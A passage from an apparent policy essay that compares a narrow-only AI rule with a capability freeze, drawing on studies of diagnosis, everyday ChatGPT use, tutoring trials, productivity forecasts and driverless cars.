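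For people with a rare or undiagnosed illness, the argument for general systems is that they cover many diseases. A classifier needs many examples of each disease, and a rare disease has few. Specialist tools exist, such as software that ranks a patient's genetic variants, but a doctor has to suspect a genetic disease before using one. A general model may suggest an illness that no one treating the patient has considered. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those who could consult a language model got the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those who couldn't. In one case, granulomatosis with polyangiitis (a rare inflammation of the blood vessels), 85.3% of the students with the model made the right diagnosis, and none of the others did.

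Students working from a tidy written case are a long way from a patient who has spent years going from one clinic to another, and a specialist would have done better than the students. Still, many such patients never reach the right specialist because nobody knows which one they need. For them even an unreliable suggestion can be valuable, provided that a doctor will order the test to check it. They would lose that under a narrow-only rule. (A diagnosis doesn't guarantee a treatment, of course, and many rare diseases have none.)

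A freeze would keep all the help that these studies measured, and more, since the general models in them are well behind the ones people can use in December 2026. It would also allow improvements that don't require a more capable model. All five versions of SymptomAI used Gemini, and the interviews did better because of different instructions. At Penda, the reduction in treatment errors tripled after coaching, while the tool ran on GPT-4o throughout.

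A freeze would forgo whatever better models could add beyond that. There is room for improvement, because about half of the visits at Penda still contained a treatment error even when the officer had AI Consult. But in the later trial, officers set aside at least part of the advice in four out of five red warnings, so a more capable model giving better advice would have faced the same problem.

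## General assistance in daily life

Health questions are a small part of what people ask general assistants. They also ask for help with homework, awkward emails, recipes, benefit forms and broken washing machines. For almost all of these, people could use a narrower tool instead, even if it is only a search engine, but these tools vary greatly in quality, and some people are much better placed than others to use them.

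### What people ask for

The largest study of everyday use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by economists working with OpenAI. It covers the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. To protect privacy, a language model sorted the messages by topic and purpose, using up to ten earlier messages for context. The researchers checked its labels against people's judgements of a public set of chats. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations.

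Practical guidance made up about 28% of ChatGPT messages, writing another 28%, and looking up information 21%. Guidance included tutoring (10% of all messages), how-to advice, and questions about health and fitness. In more than half of the writing requests, people asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate text they already had. Only 4% of messages were about programming, and 2% were about relationships and personal reflection. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier.

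These shares measure how often people ask for something, not how much it matters to them. A request for a pancake recipe counts the same as a request for help with an eviction notice. The study also leaves out company accounts and every other assistant.

ChatGPT has since grown to more than a billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and the share of messages about images and other media has risen to 7.8%. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports, based on a sample of 100,000 conversations, that the share of consumer messages about work kept falling until at least December 2025.

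People also find new uses over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorts messages into 53 kinds of task and finds that after six months the average user had tried twice as many kinds as in the first month. The count is cumulative, so it can only go up, but someone who wanted a tool for only one job would have stayed at one.

### The price of giving it up

Most people pay nothing for an assistant, so its price is a poor guide to its value. Economists instead ask how much money people would want to go without it, and call the smallest acceptable sum the *willingness to accept*. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers tested this approach on free digital services and compared the answers with results from experiments in which people really had to give up Facebook to get the money.

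Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, put the question to 1,908 American users in March 2026. Each person saw one offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, for giving up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month. One yes or no doesn't reveal anyone's exact minimum, so the researchers fitted a curve to the answers:

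$$P(\text{accept } p)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta\ln p)}}$$

Here $p$ is the offer in dollars, and the data determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The median, the offer that half of users would accept, is $p=e^{-\alpha/\beta}$, or about $11. The mean is $124.50, the area under the curve of refusals between $0 and $500. Multiplying the mean by 115 million adult users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. In July 2026, an update in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raised the total to $183 billion. All of the increase came from new users, because the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

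The estimated total benefit depends heavily on a minority of users. Half of users would give up AI for a month for a few dollars, while 12% turned down even $500. The researchers cap each person's loss at $500, so their estimate is too low if those refusals are sincere. But the offers were hypothetical, so people lost no money by refusing. The medians are also uncertain. The paper gives the July 2025 figure as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another, and the closest offers were $1 and $10, so the median had to be estimated from a fitted curve. In a small survey in December 2024, the median was 52 cents, yet two of the same economists estimated that year's benefit at $97 billion, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

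Even so, this survey is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much everyday users would lose under a narrow-only rule. People who give up their assistant can still use a search engine, a translation app or a helpful sister, and presumably they allow for that when they name a price. The main difference is that the survey covers one person stopping for one month, while the rule would apply to everyone indefinitely. The survey could therefore overstate the loss, because a student might want much less money to stop if classmates had to stop too. It could also understate the loss, because people can put off a difficult letter for a month but not forever.

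Dollar values are also a poor measure of need. Someone behind on the rent may accept $50 to give up a service that helps them a great deal, because they need the $50 more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the amount people wanted was only weakly related to income and not reliably related to having a degree. If richer people ask for more money to give up the same benefit, as one would expect, then poorer users may be getting at least as much from their assistants as richer ones.

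Surveys of what people would pay have the same problem, since people can't offer money they don't have. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the median amount people would pay for AI help was $8.99 a month for work, $5 for areas such as learning, household management and personal finance, and $2 for mental health. *LifeVal* (2026) compared such answers with outside measures, including what households already spend on similar services, and found only a moderate match. One possible reason is that people value help with tasks on which they now spend very little, such as managing their finances.

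### Translation, speech and pictures

Some of the best narrow substitutes for general AI are translation tools. Meta's NLLB-200, released in 2022, translates between 200 languages and does nothing else. A tool like this is usually enough for a menu, a street sign or a text message from a neighbour.

A translation app is less helpful when the reader needs an explanation as well as a translation. Suppose a Brazilian in London gets a letter from a former employer's solicitor, headed "without prejudice". The app will translate the phrase into Portuguese, but the reader may take it as a promise to be fair. In English law, the phrase generally means that neither side can use the letter's settlement offer as evidence in court. A general assistant can explain this and then answer the reader's next question, which is probably whether to accept the offer.

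There are about 7,000 languages, and most have too little translated text to train a translation tool in the usual way. General systems can partly overcome this problem. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini model a grammar book and a word list for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, and Gemini translated sentences about as well as a person who had studied the same material. But everyday assistants are still much weaker in small languages than in English. OpenAI reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, but the most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, which narrow tools also handle well.

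Speech recognition is an even clearer case for narrow tools. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recorded speech to turn speech into text. A deaf person who relies on live captions, or someone who dictates because typing hurts, needs little more than that. People who can't read would lose more, because a general assistant lets them ask aloud about any subject and hear the answer. Older voice assistants mostly understood a set list of commands, such as setting a timer.

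Blind people had useful narrow tools before ChatGPT existed. Microsoft's Seeing AI app has separate modes for reading print, recognising banknotes and identifying products by barcode. Each mode works because the developers knew what the user would want from the picture. With a general assistant, a user can send a photo of a fridge and ask which yoghurt will go off first, then send a photo of a shirt and ask whether the stain shows. A developer could train a model to answer any question about any picture, but it would need so much knowledge of the world that it would hardly count as narrow.

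Without general-purpose AI, blind people could still ask a person for help. The app Be My Eyes connects them by video to sighted volunteers, as it did for years before it added an AI model. But some don't want a stranger to read out their bank statement or pregnancy test, and some would rather not ask for help several times a day.

Many translation and accessibility apps now run on general models. A rule might ban these apps because of the model they use, as it might ban medical chatbots. Their users would then go back to older versions, which are slightly worse at captions and much worse at describing pictures.

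### Reading, writing and paperwork

A screen reader can read a letter aloud to someone with dyslexia, and a spelling checker can correct the reply. Neither task needs a general system. Many writing requests involve text the user has already drafted, so grammar checkers and translation apps could handle a good part of them. A developer could also train a narrow tool to rewrite difficult text in plainer words.

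These tools don't help much when the user doesn't know what to say. A parent who wants a school to assess a child for special needs may have two pages of worries and no idea which ones the school has to act on. To write a useful letter, the parent needs someone who roughly knows the rules and can pick out the relevant facts and ask for the missing ones.

Software can help with everyday problems that many people share. Tax programs ask fixed questions and fill in the return, and some American courts offer similar "guided interviews" for divorces and evictions. Most of these tools contain no AI, so a rule allowing only narrow AI wouldn't affect them. They can be more reliable than a general assistant because a lawyer has checked each question and form. But someone has to pay to build them and update them when the law changes, and people fund this only for common problems.

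A general assistant will attempt any letter, but it will get some wrong. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Assistants have improved since then, and many now look up their sources, but the risk is greater for people without a lawyer, who may not know how to check a citation. Using an assistant for an ordinary complaint to a landlord is probably safer than using it for a court case, and almost nobody hires a lawyer to write that sort of letter.

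### Tutoring, old and new

Tutoring is the everyday use with the best evidence, because researchers have run randomised experiments on both narrow software and general systems. They usually report gains in standard deviations (SD), which measure how spread out the students' scores are. A gain of 0.3 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile.

Schools have used narrow tutoring software for decades. It chooses each exercise based on the student's earlier answers and shows prewritten hints. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that most experiments with mathematics software found gains of 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations (SD), compared with about 0.3 SD for human tutors. The software can help more where ordinary teaching is weak. In India, an after-school programme built around such software raised scores by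 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi over four and a half months.

In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested a general assistant in Benin City, Nigeria. In June and July 2024, students aged about 15 attended up to twelve 90-minute sessions in their schools' computer labs after lessons. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt to make Copilot act as a tutor, then walked round to keep them on task. Applicants who lost a lottery for places got no extra teaching.

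Those who won a place scored 0.31 SD higher on the final test, which also covered computer skills and knowledge of AI. The gain in English, the main subject, was about 0.23 SD. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on the school's regular English exam, which covered the whole year's work. This is good evidence that the programme as a whole worked, but the students had up to 18 extra hours of supervised study, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from Copilot.

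There are other reasons for caution. Only 64% of the lottery's winners and 50% of its losers took the final test, though De Simone and colleagues still found a gain under cautious assumptions about how much this distorted the result. One large school accounts for much of the effect, and leaving it out cuts the overall gain to 0.16 SD. The paper compares the gain to 1.5 to 2 years of normal schooling, but the figure is that high partly because students there normally learn so little in a year.

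The language gains in Nigeria and India were the same size, but the Nigerian students made theirs in six weeks instead of four and a half months. This counts in favour of the general system, although the tests were different. Copilot was also free and needed no bank of exercises. De Simone and colleagues point out that adaptive software rarely reaches schools in sub-Saharan Africa, partly because of licence fees.

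A Turkish experiment shows how a general assistant can do harm. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) divided nearly 1,000 high-school students into three groups for mathematics practice. The first group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The second used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had teachers' notes on each problem and instructions to give hints rather than answers. The third used only books and notes.

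During practice, scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than with books alone, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On a later exam without AI, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot, apparently because they had been copying answers instead of working them out. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as students who had practised with books alone, so the safeguards prevented most of the harm, but the improvement in practice did not carry over to the exam.

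The longest trial compares a general system with narrow software more directly. Over two school years, Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned whole year groups in 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The students were behind in mathematics and already had daily catch-up sessions. The other year groups continued their usual sessions, which included practice software without a chatbot.

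Year groups using Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year relative to comparison classes, or an estimated 0.14 for students who took part all year. Khan Academy stresses that the comparison classes had other software. But the gain per hour of practice was close to what studies of Khan Academy without AI had found, so the exercises alone could explain the gain. The students hardly used the AI tutor. In sessions where they made a mistake, they messaged it only 17% of the time, and most of their messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt.

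Results have been better where teachers built the assistant into the lesson. Google tested its Gemini model with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone, and *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 SD in mathematics after eight weeks. The sessions took place during normal lessons, so extra study time is less likely to explain the gain than in Nigeria, though Google was testing its own product. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that when instructors designed the AI for their own courses, students gained 0.32 SD, mostly in supervised pen-and-paper exams. The confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true gain could be trivial or very large.

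Narrow software seems to offer much of the benefit for practising a standard syllabus, at least where a school has it. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, found that mathematics hints written by ChatGPT worked about as well as hints written by human tutors. A narrow program can store such hints and show them without any general system running, but it could not hold a conversation in English with a Nigerian teenager or help an adult teaching themselves bookkeeping from a second-hand textbook.

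### One person's week

Narrow tools work well for frequent, predictable needs, such as a deaf student's need for captions, but badly for needs that are small, varied and hard to foresee. Suppose a set of tools covers nine out of ten of the things a person might need, and the person needs seven things in a week. If the needs are independent, the chance that the tools cover all seven is $0.9^7$, or 48%, so in more than half of weeks there is at least one need they don't cover.

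Selam is an invented user, a care worker in Manchester who visits elderly people at home. She grew up speaking Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, and reads English slowly. She has an 11-year-old son and can't afford a lawyer or an accountant.

| Day | What Selam needs | What narrow tools can do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | To deal with a council letter saying it has overpaid her housing benefit | Translate the letter, but not judge whether the council is right |
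| Tuesday | To help her son with fractions | Give him exercises and hints in his school's software |
| Wednesday | To ask her manager politely for a different shift | Translate her message well enough |
| Thursday | To find out why her pay looks low | Add up the hours she enters |
| Friday | To understand a voicemail from the doctor's surgery | Transcribe and translate it |
| Saturday | To reply to the council | Offer template letters, if she can tell which one fits |
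| Sunday | To fix a washing machine that shows an error code | Find the manual |

Narrow tools can handle Selam's tasks on Tuesday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday, but the tasks on the other three days involve the most money. On Thursday the pay calculator gives a correct total for the hours she enters, but she leaves out her travel time between clients because she doesn't know it normally counts towards the British minimum wage. A general assistant might ask how she gets from one house to the next. On Monday it might notice that the council has treated one month's overtime as her regular income, and on Saturday it could use that information to draft the reply.

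The assistant might also get the benefit rules wrong, and Selam would have trouble noticing. A charity's adviser would be a better source if she could get an appointment before the deadline, and the assistant's draft would at least save time there. A narrow-only rule would take away this imperfect help, so her loss would depend on what else she could find in time. She might find nothing, whereas a neighbour whose brother works for the council might hardly notice the change.

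### Who would lose

Most people who use general assistants are not like Selam. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) estimates from website traffic that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Chatterji and colleagues report that educated people in well-paid professions are more likely to use ChatGPT for work.

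The gap between countries may be closing, but the evidence conflicts. OpenAI says that by May 2025 ChatGPT's adoption was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Liu and colleagues found that in the year to April 2025 user numbers grew 43% in high-income countries and 37% in lower-middle-income ones. Website traffic misses much of what people do in phone apps, which probably matters more in poor countries. But fast growth from almost nothing still leaves few users. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* places the unusually fast growth in countries with a yearly income of $10,000 to $40,000 per person, well above the poorest.

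Rich countries would bear most of the total loss under a narrow-only rule because people there use ChatGPT much more. About 240 of every 1,000 internet users in high-income countries used it, compared with 7 in low-income countries. Even if each of the 7 lost ten times as much as each of the 240, the poorer group's loss would be less than a third of the richer group's. The figures are 20 months old and the balance has probably shifted, but only a large shift would put most of the loss on poor countries.

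The loss per person could easily be larger for people who are blind, who live in their second language or who can't pay for advice, some of whom live in rich countries. They have fewer ways to make up the loss than a well-paid professional, who can write an email more slowly or pay an accountant. Nobody knows how many of the billion users are in these groups. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks use down by age, by country and by whether the user has a typically male or female name, but not by disability or by whether the user had anyone else to ask. An average for all users would not show how much these people lose.

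People who lack alternatives don't always benefit from an assistant, however. In Nigeria, students from better-off homes and those with higher marks gained more from Copilot, perhaps because some of the poorest had hardly used a computer before. An assistant may be most valuable to people with no other source of help, but they may also need someone to show them how to use it and when to doubt it.

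For these people, a narrow-only rule would preserve captions, basic translation and practice exercises but remove open-ended help. Those with no other source of that help would lose it rather than get it later, since no narrow tool is coming to replace it. The rule might also affect people unevenly, because some capable general models are free to download. People with a good computer and some technical skill could keep running one illegally, while people who depend on a free app could not.

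A freeze would keep all of this help available, including Selam's letter to the council. As with medical chatbots, better design could still improve the help without a more capable model. Better instructions prevented most of the harm of GPT Base in GPT Tutor, and Khan Academy has redesigned its site so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice.

It is hard to tell how much people would gain in daily life from more capable assistants. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the payment the median user would require to give up AI roughly tripled, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues find unsurprising given how much the models had improved. But the value per user had slipped by July, while the models kept improving. Newer users who care less about AI may have pulled the average down, or perhaps today's assistants are already good enough for most emails and recipes.

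Speakers of languages that assistants still handle badly have more to gain from better models than English speakers do, so they would lose more from a freeze. Developers could still improve narrow translation tools for them by collecting recordings and translated text in those languages.

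## Broad productivity growth

Economic growth comes mostly from small savings spread across the economy, such as faster invoicing or fuller lorries. An AI system's breadth should therefore matter more for growth than for developing drugs or forecasting the weather.

Economists measure these savings as productivity. *Labour productivity* is output per hour of work. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital together, where capital includes machines, buildings and software. TFP rises only when an economy gets more out of the same people and equipment, so most forecasts of AI's effect start with it.

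### General technologies and narrow machines

A *general-purpose technology* spreads through most of the economy, sets off many further inventions and keeps improving. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Such a technology can raise productivity for decades, while an ordinary invention raises it once, in one industry. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think AI has all three features, but their staff paper from the US central bank, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, is mainly about generative AI, the kind behind general assistants.

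The machines that use a general-purpose technology can still be narrow. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) describes how this happened with electricity. Early factories had one central shaft that drove every machine, so similar machines had to stand side by side along it. In the 1910s, each machine could run on its own small electric motor, so owners could arrange the machines more efficiently, which led to the assembly line. Machine learning could likewise remain a general-purpose technology under a narrow-only rule, with a separate tool for each job.

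The comparison is weaker on cost. A factory owner could attach the same kind of motor to a lathe or a fan, but a developer has to train a new narrow tool for each job. That is profitable only for common jobs, and a lot of paid work consists of one-off problems. The manager of a small hotel might spend a morning rewriting the fire instructions and then trying to find out why the laundry bill has gone up, and nobody is going to build a tool for that second task.

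### Acemoglu's calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known estimate of what AI will add, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). It rests on a result called Hulten's theorem. When an activity becomes cheaper, the whole economy gains roughly that activity's share of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) times the fall in its cost. If baking is 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy gains about 0.2%. For AI, the sum has four factors:

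$$\text{TFP gain}\approx E\times P\times C\times L$$

$E$ is the share of GDP in tasks that AI could speed up considerably. Acemoglu puts it at 20%, based on a study that rated the tasks in each occupation. $P$ is the share of those tasks for which firms would find AI worth its cost. He uses 23%, from a study of computer vision. $C$ is the saving in labour costs, 27%, the average of experiments with office workers (40%) and customer service agents (14%). $L$ is labour's share of the value of the work, 53.5%. It is included because AI that saves labour doesn't make the building or the machines cheaper.

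Multiplying $E$ by $P$ gives 4.6%, the part of the economy that AI would affect within ten years. Multiplying $C$ by $L$ gives 14.4%, the amount by which costs would fall there. Multiplying these two results gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. (An earlier draft used 57% for labour's share and got 0.71%.) According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Acemoglu then lowers the result to under 0.53% because many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success, which makes them harder to learn. Such tasks would be at least as hard for narrow tools, since a developer can't train a tool without a way to score it.

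Nobody has measured what share of the economy narrow tools could cover. The two middle rows of this table use invented figures to show how the sum responds:

| | $E$ | $P$ | $C$ | $L$ | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% |
| Illustration: narrow tools, same savings | 5% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.17% |
| Illustration: narrow tools, deep savings | 5% | 50% | 80% | 53.5% | 1.07% |
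| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |

If narrow tools reach a quarter as many tasks and save as much on each, they bring a quarter of the gain. But a tool built for one job may do it much better than a general assistant. If narrow tools cut labour costs by 80% and are adopted for half of the exposed work, the gain exceeds Acemoglu's estimate for all AI, even though they reach only a quarter as many tasks. The argument that narrow tools would bring less growth therefore depends on general systems saving a worthwhile amount on many tasks, not just attempting them.

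### Why other estimates are higher

Aghion and Bunel use the same formula as Acemoglu but estimate 0.68 percentage points of extra growth a year, within a range from 0.07 to 1.24. Their estimate is ten times his, though none of their inputs is more than about three times his. They put the share of tasks exposed to AI at 60%, based on a study of the abilities each job requires rather than its separate tasks. They raise the share of tasks worth automating to 50% because computing gets about 22% cheaper each year, which Acemoglu's figure does not account for. They also include a study of programmers, which raises the average saving to 40%.

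Aghion and Bunel's correction for cheaper computing is persuasive, since firms in 2034 won't pay 2024 prices. The 60% figure is less convincing because it is a share of tasks, and they assume that the share of GDP is similar.

They also compared AI with earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when electricity spread in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States when computers and the internet spread from the mid-1990s. If AI had a similar effect, it would add 0.8 to 1.3 points to annual productivity growth.

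Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* bases its estimate on 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude estimated that the tasks in them would have taken a professional about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that it had saved 80% of that time. If the whole American economy adopted AI over ten years and saved as much, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year, and TFP by 1.1. The calculation leaves out the time people spend checking or correcting the work. Anthropic later cut the estimate by about half after counting the tasks at which Claude fails, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. When businesses used Claude through their own software, it succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks under an hour and about 45% of those over five hours.

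Anthropic assumed that the models would not improve for ten years, so its figure is a poor forecast. It is still a fair guide to how much productivity growth a freeze might preserve, perhaps 0.9 percentage points a year if every firm adopted the models of late 2025. This is optimistic, because the company has a stake in the answer and many firms will adopt late or never.

Other forecasts vary just as widely. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* forecasts labour productivity gains of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year for the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 for Italy and Japan, which have less finance and information technology. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set out three scenarios for TFP by 2030, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists as gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over six years.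 According to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, the US Congressional Budget Office assumes a gain of 0.1 percentage points a year until 2036. Haskel and Corrado cite labour productivity forecasts of 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year.

A policymaker can learn little about the size of the gain from a thirtyfold range. But the forecasts built on this formula all multiply by the share of tasks that AI affects, which a narrow-only rule would reduce. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, that share rises from 20% to 50%. A narrow-only rule would give up little in absolute terms if Acemoglu is right, but a great deal if the most optimistic of those scenarios is right.

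### Weak links

Acemoglu's formula works well for small savings but not for very large ones. When one task becomes almost free, the economy soon has as much of it as it can use, and the other tasks, which economists call *weak links*, limit output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model around this idea. Its crucial number is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set it below one, meaning that it can't do so very well. With a value of one half, close to an estimate they cite for labour and capital, their formula for output becomes quite simple:

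$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i/x_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of spending that went on task $i$ at the start, and $x_i$ is how many times more of it gets done now. If AI does some tasks and nothing else changes, output grows to the following multiples of its old level:

| Share of tasks that AI does | AI does ten times as much | AI does an unlimited amount |
|---|---|---|
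| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

(The workers whom AI replaced could move to the remaining tasks, which would raise all of these figures without changing the pattern.)

Suppose AI already makes work on 5% of tasks ten times as productive. Making it infinitely productive on those tasks would raise the overall productivity gain from 4.7% to 5.3%. Extending the tenfold increase to another 5% of tasks would raise it to 9.9%. So once a tool is good, building one for a different job adds much more than improving the first.

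History supports this, if Jones and Tonetti have measured it correctly. They estimate that 87% of TFP growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. The draft is preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they justifiably call "heroic".

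Most of the machines that took over those tasks were narrow, so the finding is weaker evidence against narrow tools than it appears. A combine harvester only harvests, and the software that replaced travel agents only sells travel. A narrow-only rule would let firms keep automating new tasks one by one, as they did throughout those 73 years, but it would rule out the faster approach of having one system take on thousands of tasks at once.

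The future in their model depends on how fast automation spreads. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth speeds up without limit and the model breaks down around 2060. In both cases the large gains come late, because they require machines to take over nearly all of the last weak links. (Other models weigh such growth against the risk of human extinction.)

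People who build AI tend to find this far too slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix (a routine step in many calculations) very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The optimists' best reply is that a general system could take over the weak links too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the last link will be checking the work, which could hold back growth even after AI does 99% of everything else.

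Narrow tools leave deciding and checking to people, which is partly why their advocates consider them safer, but this also limits growth. The limit may not matter for a long time, because people also check most of what general systems produce today.

### Slow adoption and the latest figures

Even a very capable technology raises productivity only after firms reorganise around it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and deciding to adopt them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the economic transformation to take decades.

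Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, according to Aghion and Bunel. They count from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, and conclude that AI should raise productivity about now. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would move the date to the 2050s, so the analogy doesn't give a reliable date. Firms can start using an AI assistant without rebuilding a factory, which should make adoption faster than it was for electricity. Yet Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

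Official figures don't yet show a clear effect of AI on productivity. American labour productivity was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That equals the average since 1947. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). One quarter's figure is a poor guide to a trend. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small, and that the improvement of recent years mostly began before generative AI spread.

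McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report in *Q3 2026* that British output per hour rose by 2.5% over the same year, with output up 2.0% and hours worked down 0.5%. Without knowing why hours fell, one can't credit AI with the improvement.

Building AI has a more visible effect on the economy than using it. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, and Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) attributes part of this growth to AI investment, though imported equipment offset much of it. A narrow-only rule would presumably cut this investment sharply, because general models need most of the new data centres, and GDP might well fall for a while. But spending on data centres is a cost that investors accept in the hope of a later benefit, so the fall in spending would overstate what the public lost.

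Slow adoption reduces how much productivity growth a freeze would sacrifice in its early years, since firms would still be learning to use today's models. It reduces the loss less under a narrow-only rule, which would withdraw general systems just as firms were starting to reorganise around them.

### Driverless cars

A specialised system can still bring a large gain in one industry. Driverless cars are the clearest example. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, now provides more than half a million driverless rides a week in American cities.

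Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo did the comparison itself and had to judge which human drivers were comparable, but the gap is wide enough that its cars would probably still be safer under a less favourable comparison.

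GDP would not count much of this benefit. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and the repairs and hospital bills after a crash add to GDP. Commuters aren't paid to drive themselves to work, so letting them read instead wouldn't add to GDP. GDP does include paid driving. If paid driving made up 2% of the economy and driverless vehicles halved its cost (both numbers are invented), the economy would gain about 1%, more than Acemoglu expects from all AI in ten years.

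That gain is still some way off, and setbacks in late 2026 help explain why. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, though it said there had been no crashes or injuries. By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

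A self-driving car has to turn camera and sensor data into steering and braking, but it also has to understand unusual scenes, such as a police car parked across the lanes. Waymo wrote in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it had used Google's Gemini, a general AI model, to train the part of its software that interprets rare situations. As with medical chatbots, a law that judged components might restrict a Waymo car, although the car can only drive. If Waymo had to remove that part, its cars would presumably stay on the roads where they already do well and take longer to reach others.

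### Growth through research

The forecasts built on Acemoglu's formula cover the cost of producing today's goods and services. Long-run growth depends on new ideas, and the essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that this channel matters most and that Acemoglu dismisses it in a single sentence. Aghion and Bunel also leave it out of their figure, which they say may therefore be too low. They expect the gain from cheaper production to stop once every firm has adopted AI, whereas better research could raise the growth rate permanently.

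Economists often use a narrow tool as their example of AI in research. Aghion and Bunel mention AlphaFold and GNoME. Jones and Tonetti also cite AlphaFold, as do Carollo and colleagues. On that evidence, a narrow-only rule would preserve a good deal of AI's benefit to research. In mathematics, however, narrow tools used to lead but no longer do.

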